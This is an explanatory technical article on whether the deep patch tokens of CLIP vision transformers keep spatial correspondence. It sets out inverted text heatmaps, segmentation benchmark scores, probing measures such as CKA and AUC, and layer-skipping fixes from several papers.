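# Loss of spatial correspondence in the deep patch tokens of CLIP vision encoders

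## What is a patch token, and what could it mean for one to lose its place?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of neural networks that measure how well an image and a text match. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the first CLIP models at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each produce a single vector in a shared space. After training, the vector for a photograph of a flamingo should lie closer to the vector for "a photo of a flamingo" than to the vectors for unrelated sentences.

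Some of CLIP's image encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and carry one vector for each patch, the patch token, through all of their layers. People who segment images with CLIP, or who draw heatmaps of its inner workings, generally treat the token in the third row and fifth column, for example, as a description of the image at that spot. They rely on spatial correspondence, which means that the token at each grid position represents the image content there. The design does not guarantee this in the later layers, because every layer mixes the tokens with one another and the training compares only one summary vector per image with text. Researchers disagree about how much of the correspondence survives, partly because they mean different things by it.

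### From pixels to tokens

The design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches of P by P pixels, gives HW/P² patches. The CLIP model ViT-B/16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and uses patches of 16 by 16, so its grid has 14 rows and 14 columns, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of 768 numbers, the width of the model (the two figures match by coincidence at this model size). The encoder then adds one more vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, for a total of 197 tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image, belongs to no patch, and is used to collect a summary of the image.

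So far, a patch's vector doesn't depend on where the patch lies in the image. The encoder therefore adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector specific to that token's slot. These embeddings start with no information about the two-dimensional layout, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that they acquire it during training. Neighbouring patches end up with similar embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column. Because the encoder adds these embeddings only once, at the input, Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2024) suspect in *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours* that positional information may fade in later layers.

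The vision transformers that OpenAI trained differ in grid and depth:

| Model | Input (pixels) | Patch tokens | Blocks | Width | Attention heads | Size of final vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 49 | 12 | 768 | 12 | 512 |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 196 | 12 | 768 | 12 | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 256 | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 768 |
| ViT-L/14-336px | 336 | 576 | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 768 |

### What a block does to a token

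ViT-B/16 passes its 197 tokens through 12 blocks of identical design, each with its own weights. A block has an attention layer followed by a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each takes a normalised copy of the tokens, rescaled to a standard mean and spread, and adds its output to the unnormalised tokens. A token is thus a running sum of its starting vector and everything the layers have added since, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream.

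The attention layer moves content between positions. From every token it computes three shorter vectors with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, one attention head computes

$$\mathrm{head} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of a query. The product of the queries with the keys gives a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax turns each token's row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output for that token is the average of all 197 value vectors under those weights. ViT-B/16 has 12 such heads in each block, with d = 64. The layer joins their outputs end to end and applies one more learned matrix before adding the result to the residual stream.

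An attention head might compute its update to the token over a flamingo's neck from a weighted average of value vectors, with a weight of 0.1 on the token's own vector and the other 0.9 spread over vectors from the water. The block adds this update to the token's earlier state, so the neck token keeps that state but now also contains content from the water. The MLP applies the same two-layer network to each token separately, so attention is the only way content from one patch can get into another patch's token.

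After the input stage, a token's grid position is only its index in a list, and attention ignores the order of that list. If someone shuffled the 196 patch tokens just after the encoder added the position embeddings, the later blocks would compute the same vectors in the shuffled order, and the class token would not change. Token 40 is related to patch 40 only because its running sum started from that patch's embedding. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that starting point remains after twelve blocks have added to the sum.

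### What the loss reaches

After the last block, the encoder normalises the class token and multiplies it by a projection matrix to get a vector of 512 numbers that represents the image. The text encoder produces 512 numbers for the caption in much the same way. Because the class token is a running sum, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, could split the image vector into a part for each head and patch.

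Training works on batches of B image-text pairs; Radford and colleagues used B = 32,768. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, of image i and text j. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image i matches its own caption better than it matches the other 32,767 captions, and the second is small when caption i matches its own image better than it matches the other images. The temperature τ, which the model also learns, sets how sharply the loss separates the true pair from similar but incorrect pairs.

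No patch token appears in this formula. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* that CLIP's training makes no use of the patch tokens that leave the final layer, and *RA-ClipScore* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, describes them as discarded. The patch tokens entering the last block are used, because the class token's query attends to their keys and values. The block also computes queries for the patch tokens, averages values for them and passes them through the MLP, but deleting the results would not change any similarity score.

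The gradient, the signal by which training adjusts a network, follows the same paths in reverse. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) explain the consequences in *The Explainability Illusion*. The patch outputs of the last block receive no gradient, but the patch tokens one block earlier do, because the class token attends to them. Training adjusts the last block's query matrix and MLP only according to their effect on the class token, so it never tunes them to process patch tokens.

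A comparison by Schaffer and colleagues suggests that lack of training does not fully explain the odd behaviour of CLIP's deep patch tokens, although Zhao and colleagues come close to concluding that it does. Schaffer and colleagues counted the images in which an object's own patches matched its name better, on average, than the background did. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the share was 14.3 per cent at the output of the last block and only 2.0 per cent one block earlier, where the tokens do get a gradient. At both depths, then, the result was usually an inverted map, in which the background matches the object's name better than the object does. Every contrastive model in the comparison had inverted maps at both depths.

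The gradient that reaches those earlier tokens trains them as sources for the class token, whose update is a weighted sum over positions. Swapping the vectors of two patch tokens at the input to the last block would leave that sum, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Training can thus make the set of patch tokens informative about the image without tying any piece of information to the location it came from.

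### Matching one patch token to text

Researchers usually find out what a patch token represents by treating it as if it were the class token. They apply the final normalisation and the projection matrix to it, then take the cosine similarity between the result and the text vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a flamingo". This method, called the patch-text readout, needs no further training because all of its parts come with the model.

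Researchers use the similarity between a patch and a name in two ways. With a single name, the 196 similarities form a map for comparing patches. With a list of names, each patch takes the name that scores highest for it, as Hajimiri and colleagues describe, which gives a segmentation of the image. The two results can disagree. Suppose the patches on the bird score 0.22 for "flamingo" and 0.20 for "water", and the patches around it score 0.25 for "flamingo" and 0.27 for "water". The map for "flamingo" is inverted, with higher scores around the bird than on it, but every patch still gets its correct name.

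The standard measure for a segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for one class is the area that the prediction and the true region share, divided by the total area they cover together. If the bird fills 20 cells of the grid and the prediction marks 20 cells, 10 of them correctly, the two together cover 30 cells and the score is 10/30, or 33 per cent. The mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes. Because the score depends on location, a model that finds exactly the right two categories in an image but swaps their regions scores zero on both. *SCLIP* (Wang, Mei and Yuille, 2023) reports that plain CLIP reaches 5.7 per cent mIoU on the COCO-Stuff benchmark.

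The result also depends on where in the block one applies the readout. *TraceCLIP* (2026) measures how accurately image regions can be named from several points inside the last block of ViT-B/16. The attention layer's output alone scored 35.7, while the residual stream scored 15.1 after that output was added to it. Both vectors come from the same grid position in the same block, so a poor result from one readout is weak evidence about what the position holds.

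### Four claims about a token and its place

A statement that CLIP's patch tokens "lose spatial information" can deny any of four claims, and each has its own test.

- The token's position can be decoded from it. The test is a probe, a small classifier that someone trains on many tokens to predict row and column.
- The content of its patch can be decoded from it. Here a probe has to recover some property of the patch, such as its colour or the object it belongs to.
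- Its patch-text readout names what is there. This asks for more than decodable content, since the content must lie along the directions that CLIP's own projection and text vectors use.
- Its state depends mainly on its own pixels. No readout can settle this. One has to change pixels inside and outside the patch and see which change moves the token more.

A strip of three patches, one with a flamingo and two with water, is enough to pull these apart. Let each token start as a single number, its evidence for "flamingo": 4 for the bird and 1 for each patch of water. One attention layer sums the evidence of all the patches, which makes 6, and adds that total to every token after multiplying it by a constant α. The final readout divides by α. The class token starts at zero, so it ends at 6 whatever α is, and no loss that depends on the class token can distinguish one α from another. The patch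 tokens end at 6 + (own evidence)/α:

| α | Class token | Flamingo patch | Water patch | Water patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| −1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 6 | 6.04 | 6.01 | 6.01 |

With α = −1 the map is inverted, but each patch's content can still be decoded exactly by subtracting 6 and reversing the sign. With α = 100 the content can also be decoded, at least without noise, but the bird's token before the division is 604, of which 4 came directly from its own pixels. The two water tokens are identical in every row, so their positions cannot be decoded. Adding a position code to each token and erasing the token's own evidence would make its position decodable but remove its content.

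The arithmetic simplifies a theorem by Schaffer and colleagues. They constructed a one-block transformer that computes the best possible classifier for a small synthetic task, and its outputs are the same for every positive α and every α of −1 or below. Its maps are right on average when α is positive, inverted when α is −1 or below, and flatter as α grows in either direction. The theorem shows that a model can classify images as well as possible whether its maps are right, inverted, or nearly flat. However, the constructed model is tiny, and the theorem does not predict which kind of map a real CLIP model will produce.

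A correct name also doesn't prove that a token depends on its own pixels. A patch from the middle of a flamingo's wing may show only pink, which could equally be a dress or a painted wall. If its token scores highest for "flamingo", the rest of the information must have come from the surroundings. That helps with segmentation, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to claim that these particular pixels drove a component of the network. Conversely, a token can depend on its own pixels without yielding a correct name. Before the first block, each patch token depends only on its own pixels and its position embedding, but in the early layers of the CLIP model that Schaffer and colleagues traced, the readout does not separate objects from background at all.

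Published arguments often do not keep these claims separate. In one image, Wang and colleagues found that CLIP identified the right categories, including flamingo and water, but swapped their locations. They concluded that the patch representations are misaligned with the image and that CLIP learns "spatial-invariant" features, which are much alike at all positions. They also based this conclusion on the similarity of the last layer's attention patterns across positions. The swapped labels alone would not support it, because the row for α = −1 also has swapped scores, even though the content of its tokens never moved.

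Changing the input pixels comes closer to testing dependence. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) studies a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet class labels, which is related to CLIP's encoder but is not CLIP itself. Its background tokens tended to match the class token better than its object tokens did. Masking the best-matching patches in the input, even when they covered more than half of the image, did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. The paper infers that information about the object had spread into the background tokens during training. That is plausible, but the masking shows only that the classifier does not need those pixels. Showing where the background tokens got their content would require masking the object and recomputing them.

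A token's influence on the output is separate from all four claims. *Where To Look?* (2026) traced how strongly individual tokens in CLIP affect the image-text score and compared this with the overlap between each token's patch and the box around the object. Over 100 samples, the correlation was 0.062. The overlap measure is intersection over union, so a patch that lies wholly inside a box twenty times its size scores only 0.05. The paper's featured example, an influential token with an overlap of 0.049, may well have been on the object. Other influential tokens had no overlap at all, but even they have not necessarily lost their place. A token that accurately represents water can still raise the score for "flamingo" if captions about flamingos tend to come with pictures of water.

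## What happens when each patch token is matched to text?

A simple first test of spatial correspondence is to segment images by applying the patch-text readout to an unmodified CLIP model. Wang and colleagues did this with ViT-B/16 and got only 3.1 per cent mIoU on ADE20K and 5.7 per cent on COCO-Stuff, whereas models trained on labelled regions often reach about 40 per cent. A lack of visual knowledge is unlikely to explain the low scores, because CLIP classifies whole ImageNet photographs with over 70 per cent accuracy.

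A low score alone doesn't show whether the tokens have lost the information about what is where or still hold it in a form that the readout decodes incorrectly. The maps are evidence for the second explanation, because many of them are wrong in a very regular way.

### How low the scores are, and why papers disagree

A table in *TraceCLIP* (2026) gives unmodified CLIP an average of 12.6 over five benchmarks with ViT-B/16 and 5.4 with the larger ViT-L/14. Those rows come from *ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024). When *TraceCLIP* repeated the ViT-B/16 test with its own code, the average was 11.9. The five corresponding scores from Wang and colleagues average 15.2.

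| Model and source | VOC20 | Context59 | COCO-Stuff | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Wang and colleagues | 49.4 | 11.1 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 15.2 |
| ViT-B/16, *TraceCLIP*, main table | 41.8 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| ViT-B/16, *TraceCLIP*, own run | 38.1 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| ViT-L/14, *TraceCLIP*, main table | 15.8 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

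One benchmark, VOC20, accounts for most of each average. It has only 20 classes and leaves out the background, so only the pixels on labelled objects count. If the only labelled object in a photograph is a cat, a model that labels every patch "cat" gets a perfect score without locating anything. VOC21 uses the same photographs but adds the background as a class, so the model also has to find where the cat ends. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CLIP scored 49.4 on VOC20 and 18.8 on VOC21. An average over several benchmarks therefore depends heavily on how many of them include a background class. Wang and colleagues' headline average for CLIP, 14.1, covers eight benchmarks, three of which include one.

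Researchers also prepare the images differently. The encoder takes a small square input, so they usually resize a photograph and slide a window across it. Wang and colleagues set the shorter side to 336 pixels for most benchmarks and move a 224-pixel window in steps of 112. *TraceCLIP* uses a 448-pixel window in steps of 224, which gives the encoder a grid of 28 by 28 patches, four times as many as in training. When Wang and colleagues varied only the image size, window and step for their modified version of CLIP, its VOC21 score ranged from 56.5 to 60.4.

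Prompt wording and post-processing also affect the scores. *TraceCLIP* averages the text vectors of many prompt templates for each class and merges the scores of synonyms. Some papers smooth the predicted regions. One smoothing method, pixel-adaptive mask refinement, raised unmodified CLIP's average over the eight benchmarks from 14.1 to 15.2, although it lowered the score on one of them. Even within the SCLIP paper, CLIP's score on Context59 is 11.1 in one table and 13.3 in another. A difference of a point or two between papers therefore means little, but none of these choices brings plain CLIP close to 40 on ADE20K or COCO-Stuff. They also can't explain why ViT-L/14 does so much worse than ViT-B/16, since both scores come from the same comparison.

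### Noisy, flat and inverted maps

The map for a single name can go wrong in several ways. Take an image with two patches of flamingo and two of water, and suppose that the similarities to "flamingo" are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Map for "flamingo" | Flamingo patches | Water patches | Flamingo mean minus water mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.26, 0.25 | 0.21, 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Noisy | 0.20, 0.27 | 0.26, 0.21 | 0 |
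| Nearly flat | 0.231, 0.230 | 0.230, 0.231 | 0 |
| Inverted | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.25 | −0.05 |

The noisy map and the flat one have the same difference in means, and they can also look alike on screen. Plotting code often rescales each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This turns the nearly flat row into 1, 0, 0, 1, so differences of a thousandth appear as strong contrast.

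CLIP's maps contain noise. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe spots of high similarity in places unrelated to the label. They found much the same spots in the map for an empty string, so part of a patch's score doesn't depend on the text. This part can spoil a heatmap for one name because it raises some patches above others. It matters much less for segmentation, which gives each patch the name with the highest score, because adding the same amount to every name's score doesn't change which is highest.

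The evidence for flat maps is weaker. Wang and colleagues argue that CLIP's features are very similar at all positions, but the swapped labels in their flamingo image show that the features are not identical. Each patch was given one of ten names, including names for absent things such as a building and a person. If every map had been perfectly flat, every patch would have received the same name. Nearly flat maps could still produce the swap, since a tiny margin is enough to decide a patch's label, but those margins would have to follow the layout of the scene.

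Li and colleagues (2023) call the inverted pattern "opposite visualization". To measure it, they rescaled each map from 0 to 1 and subtracted the mean score outside the named object from the mean score inside it. In percentage points, this contrast can range from −100 to 100. They tested five CLIP models on four datasets, and the contrast was negative in all 20 cases, between −9.9 and −27.9. For ViT-B/16, it was −19.9 on the VOC photographs and −23.4 on COCO.

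Two of the five models were CLIP ResNets, which are convolutional networks with a single attention layer at the end. Their maps were also inverted, so inversion does not require a long stack of attention blocks, although such a stack may mix the patch tokens of a vision transformer.

*TraceCLIP* found the same direction of error with a different measure. For each object in COCO, it identified the patch whose final token best matched the object's name. That patch lay inside the object's box for 19.9 per cent of objects with ViT-B/16 and 14.0 per cent with ViT-L/14. In both models, patches inside the box also matched the name less well on average than patches outside it.

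### How often does the object beat the background?

An average contrast of −20 could come from a few badly inverted images among many ordinary ones. The measurement that Schaffer and colleagues published in October 2026 counts images instead. They used PartImageNet++, a collection of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. A patch token belongs to the object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline, and to the background otherwise. Each token gets a score s_j from the patch-text readout for the object's name. With M as the set of object tokens and M^c as the set of background tokens, the two means are

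$$S_{\mathrm{obj}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}s_j,\qquad S_{\mathrm{bg}}=\frac{1}{|M^c|}\sum_{j\in M^c}s_j$$

The summary figure, A, is the share of images in which S_obj is greater than S_bg. Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if A is at least 66.7 per cent and inverted if A is below 33.3 per cent. They call models in between "unexplainable", because the score doesn't reliably separate object from background in either direction.

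The same test was applied to vision transformers trained to assign ImageNet labels. These models have no text encoder, so each patch token is fed to the classification layer in place of the class token, and the patch's score is the layer's output for the correct class.

| Model | A, second-to-last block (%) | A, last block (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2.0 | 14.3 |
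| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 98.4 | 93.8 |
| Supervised ViT-L/16 | 97.8 | 98.2 |

The paper's main results, including the 2.0 and 4.3 per cent for CLIP, come from the second-to-last block because the training loss does not depend on the last block's patch outputs. Segmentation with unmodified CLIP normally uses the last block's output, so the right-hand column is the relevant comparison for the mIoU scores. Many of the supervised classifiers score about 98 per cent at the second-to-last block, though a few are inverted like CLIP.

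Besides OpenAI's models, Schaffer and colleagues tested 29 models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, with training sets of 80 million to 2 billion images. All 29 were inverted, with A between 2.0 and 13.8 per cent. More training generally made the inversion more consistent. For ViT-B/16, A was 13.8 per cent with the least data and the shortest training, and 2.2 per cent with the most data and the longest training. The maps also become increasingly inverted with depth after the early blocks.

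The measure A is coarse because it counts an object that loses narrowly the same as one that loses widely. A model with A at 50 per cent might produce flat maps for every image, or strongly aligned maps for half of the images and strongly inverted ones for the rest. Inversion also does not explain all of the segmentation results. ViT-L/14 has less than half the average mIoU of ViT-B/16 in *TraceCLIP*'s table, but its objects lose to the background only slightly more often at the last block.

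### An inverted map still separates object from background

If CLIP's deep tokens contained no information about where the object was, the object should have the higher mean in roughly half of the images. For ViT-B/16, it has the higher mean in only 2 per cent. Choosing the group of tokens with the lower mean would therefore identify the object about 98 per cent of the time, so the readout must depend on something that differs between object and background.

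A very low value of A need not come from the content of the patches. Photographers tend to put objects near the middle, so a pattern of low scores in the centre and high scores at the edges would also produce a very low A, even if it were the same for every image. Comparing each map with the outline of the object in a different photograph would test for this. The means also don't show how much the scores overlap. Many patches on the object may score higher than many in the background even when the object's mean is lower.

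Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, reversed the maps of patch-to-text scores by rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 and replacing every score m with 1 − m. With ViT-B/16, this raised mIoU from 17.5 to 36.3 on VOC and from 9.8 to 24.8 on COCO, without any training.

These scores are not comparable with the segmentation results above, because Li and colleagues tested only names of things that were in the image and searched for the cut-off that best fitted the true region in each image. Even a useless map scores above zero under this method, because a very low cut-off marks the whole image as the object. If the object fills 17 per cent of the image, the overlap score is then 17 per cent. Before reversal, all five CLIP models scored between 17.3 and 18.0 on VOC, which suggests that they did little better than a useless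 map. The reversed map scores much higher, so it must separate many individual patches correctly, though it is still far from a clean outline.

In another experiment from the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues froze CLIP and trained new linear projections for the image and text vectors on about 3 million captioned images. When the class token represented the image during this training, the patch maps remained inverted, with a contrast of −13.9. When they instead represented the image by the largest value of each feature across all patches, the contrast became +16.7. The patch tokens were identical in both cases, so the projections determined whether the object scored above or below the background. The second pair of projections could recover a good deal of the object's location.

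Both experiments concern only the distinction between object and background, which requires little spatial information. A token could indicate that it lies on the main object while holding little information about its own patch. Identifying what is at a given position is harder, and CLIP's patch tokens match poorly to the correct names even when the object's location is provided. When *TraceCLIP* averaged the final ViT-B/16 tokens inside an object's true box and compared the average with the COCO category names, the best match was correct for only 11.3 per cent of objects.

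Choosing the lowest-scoring name instead of the highest would not fix this. Suppose a patch on the flamingo scores 0.22 for "flamingo", 0.25 for "water" and 0.15 for "building", and a patch of water scores 0.26, 0.21 and 0.14 for the same names. Choosing the highest score swaps the bird and the water, as in the example from Wang and colleagues. Choosing the lowest labels both patches "building", because a name unrelated to the image scores low everywhere. Choosing the lowest works only after removing "building" from the list, for example by first using the class token to find which names fit the whole image.

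## How much do deep tokens still say about their own patch?

The results so far compare CLIP's patch tokens with text vectors, so a bad map could result from the comparison rather than the tokens themselves. Other tests leave text out and compare the tokens with input pixels, one another or grid positions. The two older studies that shaped this debate used image classifiers rather than CLIP and reached opposite conclusions about the last layer.

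### Comparing deep tokens with input patches

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a token in the final block still resembles the patch it started from. The models were ViT-B/32, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, trained to classify images from JFT-300M, a large labelled dataset.

In ViT-L/16, a token has 1,024 numbers and a patch has 768 colour values, so one can't compare them directly. Raghu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which asks whether two kinds of vector find the same images similar. Take m images, one token position p and one patch position q. Let X hold the token at p for each image, one per row, and let Y hold the pixels at q. The matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ give the similarity of every pair of images, first according to the token and then according to the pixels. If K′ and L′ are these matrices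 after centring,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{a,b}K'_{ab}L'_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}K'^{2}_{ab}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}L'^{2}_{ab}}}$$

The score is 1 when the two sets of similarities differ only in scale, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Repeating the calculation for every q gives a heatmap of how closely the token at p resembles each input patch.

Tokens in the final block most resembled their own patches, except near the edges of the image, where they also resembled other patches along the edge. The similarity was much less local in a vision transformer trained with global average pooling, which has no class token and classifies the image from the average of its final patch tokens.

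This is evidence that a token keeps some of its own patch's content. The position embedding can't explain it, because centring removes any vector that is the same in every image. However, the position of the peak doesn't show how much of the token comes from its own patch. A token could get most of its state from the rest of the image and still resemble its own patch more than any other single patch.

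Raghu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on individual tokens of ViT-B/32, using ten labelled images for each ImageNet class. In the top layer of the average-pooled model, one token predicted the image's class about as well as all the tokens pooled. In the class-token model, single patch tokens did poorly. The researchers think this is because those tokens held local information rather than information about the whole image. The paper's heatmaps support that explanation, although a token that held neither would also do poorly.

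CLIP's vision transformers also have a class token, so they are closer to the more localised design. But they were trained with captions instead of class labels, and Raghu and colleagues didn't test any of them.

### Does the last layer make all tokens alike?

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, concluded that spatial information disappears only in the last layer. They studied individual features inside the MLP, which in ViT-B/16 expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072 before shrinking it again. For each feature, they adjusted an image of random noise to maximise the feature's total activation over all patches. They also found the ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most and mapped its activation patch by patch.

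One feature in layer 5 was active on the gravel in a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, but not on the lizard. In the last layer, a feature for shopping carts was active almost evenly across the whole photograph. Ghiasi and colleagues compared this layer to average pooling and tested the idea on a ViT-B/16 classifier:

| Input to the classification layer | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Class token, unmodified network | 84.20 |
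| Class token, kept apart from the patches until the last block | 78.61 |
| Single patch token, average over positions | 75.75 |
| Single patch token, best position | 80.16 |

For the second row, they gave the class token a constant value and let it interact with the patch tokens only in block 12. The high accuracy shows that one block is enough for the class token to collect most of the information needed for classification. For the last two rows, they fed individual patch tokens to the classification layer without retraining it. They inferred that all tokens contain roughly the same information after the last layer.

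The accuracies show that a typical patch token contains enough information about the whole image to classify it, but the token may also contain information about its own patch. In the strip of three patches from the first section, α = 100 brings every token close to 6, so any of them could replace the class token, but each token still contains its own evidence. In the supervised ViT-B/16 that Schaffer and colleagues tested, the last block's tokens were not interchangeable, since they usually scored higher on the object than in the background.

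The two papers still conflict, because single patch tokens classified images well in one and poorly in the other. The models had different patch sizes and training data. The readouts also differed, since Ghiasi and colleagues reused the model's own classification layer while Raghu and colleagues fitted new classifiers to a few examples. Neither paper applied both readouts to the same model, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

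None of the accuracies in the table comes from CLIP. For CLIP, Ghiasi and colleagues visualise features, including some that respond to broad concepts such as music or death. Researchers working on CLIP nevertheless often describe the last layer in a similar way. *RA-ClipScore*, for example, cites earlier research for the claim that CLIP's spatial information largely fades in the final layer, and so bypasses that layer's attention for its patch tokens. Layer-by-layer measurements on CLIP suggest that the decline starts earlier.

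### Do tokens on the same kind of thing resemble each other?

Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, measured what they call visual discriminability. They take two patches from labelled images and use the cosine similarity of their tokens to predict whether both patches show the same category. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random same-category pair has a higher similarity than a random pair from different categories:

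$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(\,\mathrm{sim}_{\mathrm{same}}>\mathrm{sim}_{\mathrm{different}}\,)$$

Suppose two same-category pairs have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, and two different-category pairs have 0.8 and 0.4. If we compare each same-category pair with each different-category pair, the same-category pair has the higher similarity in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

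Their other measure, semantic alignment, does use text. They pass each layer's tokens through a version of the last block that has no residual connection or MLP and in which each token attends only to itself. They then compare the outputs with the category names and record how often the best match is correct.

Zhou and colleagues applied both measures to 1,000 training images from each of four datasets. Discriminability rose through the early layers and later fell sharply, across layers 10 and 11 of 12 in ViT-B/16 and layers 17 to 23 of 24 in ViT-L/14. The paper's abstract puts the decline in the last 3 and last 8 layers, respectively, which includes the final layer, but the measurements stop one layer earlier. Semantic alignment rose through most of the network and levelled off in the last layers, where discriminability fell.

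The AUC at the second-to-last layer was still well above chance:

| Dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| VOC | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Context | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| ADE20K | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.73 | 0.64 |

So the tokens still separate categories to some extent at a depth where Schaffer and colleagues found the text maps almost always inverted. The two results are compatible because reversing the sign of what distinguishes each token does not change the similarities between tokens. The lower AUC of ViT-L/14 may also help explain its poor segmentation, which inversion alone did not explain.

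Global content does not necessarily reduce the AUC either. Adding the same vector to every token in an image makes the tokens more alike, but it can leave the order of their similarities unchanged. The fall in AUC therefore suggests that the change varies between tokens. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall partly to high-norm tokens, which receive attention from nearly every position in the deeper layers.

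But a high AUC doesn't show that a token describes its own patch. If the tokens on a flamingo's beak and wing contained only "flamingo", they would score perfectly on this test, although nothing in them would distinguish the beak from the wing. Tokens that recorded only the black of the beak and the pink of the wing would score badly. This may be why discriminability is lower in the early layers, where the tokens have had less chance to mix. The rise towards the middle layers could come from attention spreading content within each object. The curve measures how well the tokens separate the categories at their locations, not how much each token retains from its own pixels.

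Zhou and colleagues weakened the late layers to test whether they harm segmentation. In layers 10 and 11 of ViT-B/16, they multiplied a token's existing state by 1.1 and the attention and MLP outputs by 0.9. The average mIoU over four benchmarks rose from 27.5 to 28.1 per cent. Doing the same in layers 17 to 23 of ViT-L/14 raised it from 25.0 to 26.8 per cent. These baselines already included changes to the last layer, so the gains came from correcting a problem in earlier layers.

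In a more drastic test, they removed layers 20 to 23 of ViT-L/14 and fed the output of layer 19 directly to the last layer. The average over eight benchmarks rose from the baseline's 34.9 to 40.8, although VOC20 fell from 80.0 to 77.3. The shortened model also included two of their other corrections, so skipping the layers doesn't account for the whole gain. Their full method, which keeps all the layers, reached 42.7, so the late layers are still useful even though they make it harder to tell regions apart.

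### Middle layers for grouping, deep layers for naming

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Knowledge of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, found a similar rise and fall in eight models, including OpenAI's CLIP and two families trained on other data, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP. They used the same kind of AUC but calculated it from the attention keys, comparing only patches within the same COCO-Stuff image. The score was highest in the middle layers, around layers 8 and 9 for the ViT-L models, and poor in the final layer.

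If the keys separate two categories, the tokens must contain the information needed to do so. But the keys may fail to separate categories that the tokens distinguish, because the projection from token to key can discard information. The poor final-layer score could therefore reflect the keys alone, but Zhou and colleagues found that the tokens also become less discriminative with depth.

Liu and colleagues used the similarity of keys to set the attention weights in the last block, so that each patch draws mainly on patches like itself. Using keys from a middle layer instead of the final layer improved the average mIoU over four benchmarks from 24.2 to 29.6 for OpenAI's ViT-B and from 26.2 to 32.6 for its ViT-L.

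The middle layers are less useful for naming what is in each region. Liu and colleagues suspected that attention in the deep layers spreads the dominant category over the image, so that patches around a horse, for example, also match "horse". To test this, they recomputed the output of block i with its MLP but without its attention, and applied the value matrix of the last block, W_V:

$$\tilde{v}_i = W_V\left(x_{i-1}+\mathrm{MLP}(x_{i-1})\right)$$

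Here x_{i−1} is the token entering the block. Vectors from progressively earlier layers grouped patches better but matched the correct names less often. In most models, naming accuracy dropped sharply at the fourth-to-last layer.

In the example photographs, fewer unrelated patches received the dominant category's name when the vectors came from the third-to-last layer. Combining the last three layers raised the average mIoU over five benchmarks from 39.8 to 40.7 for OpenAI's ViT-B, and from 41.8 to 43.3 for a large MetaCLIP model. Liu and colleagues conclude that the deep layers contain valid local semantics. This conclusion is reasonable if "local" means that a vector helps name the region around it.

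The result doesn't show that this information came from the patch's own pixels. Skipping attention in one block doesn't undo the attention in earlier blocks. In a 24-layer model, a token entering the third-to-last block has already passed through 21 attention layers.

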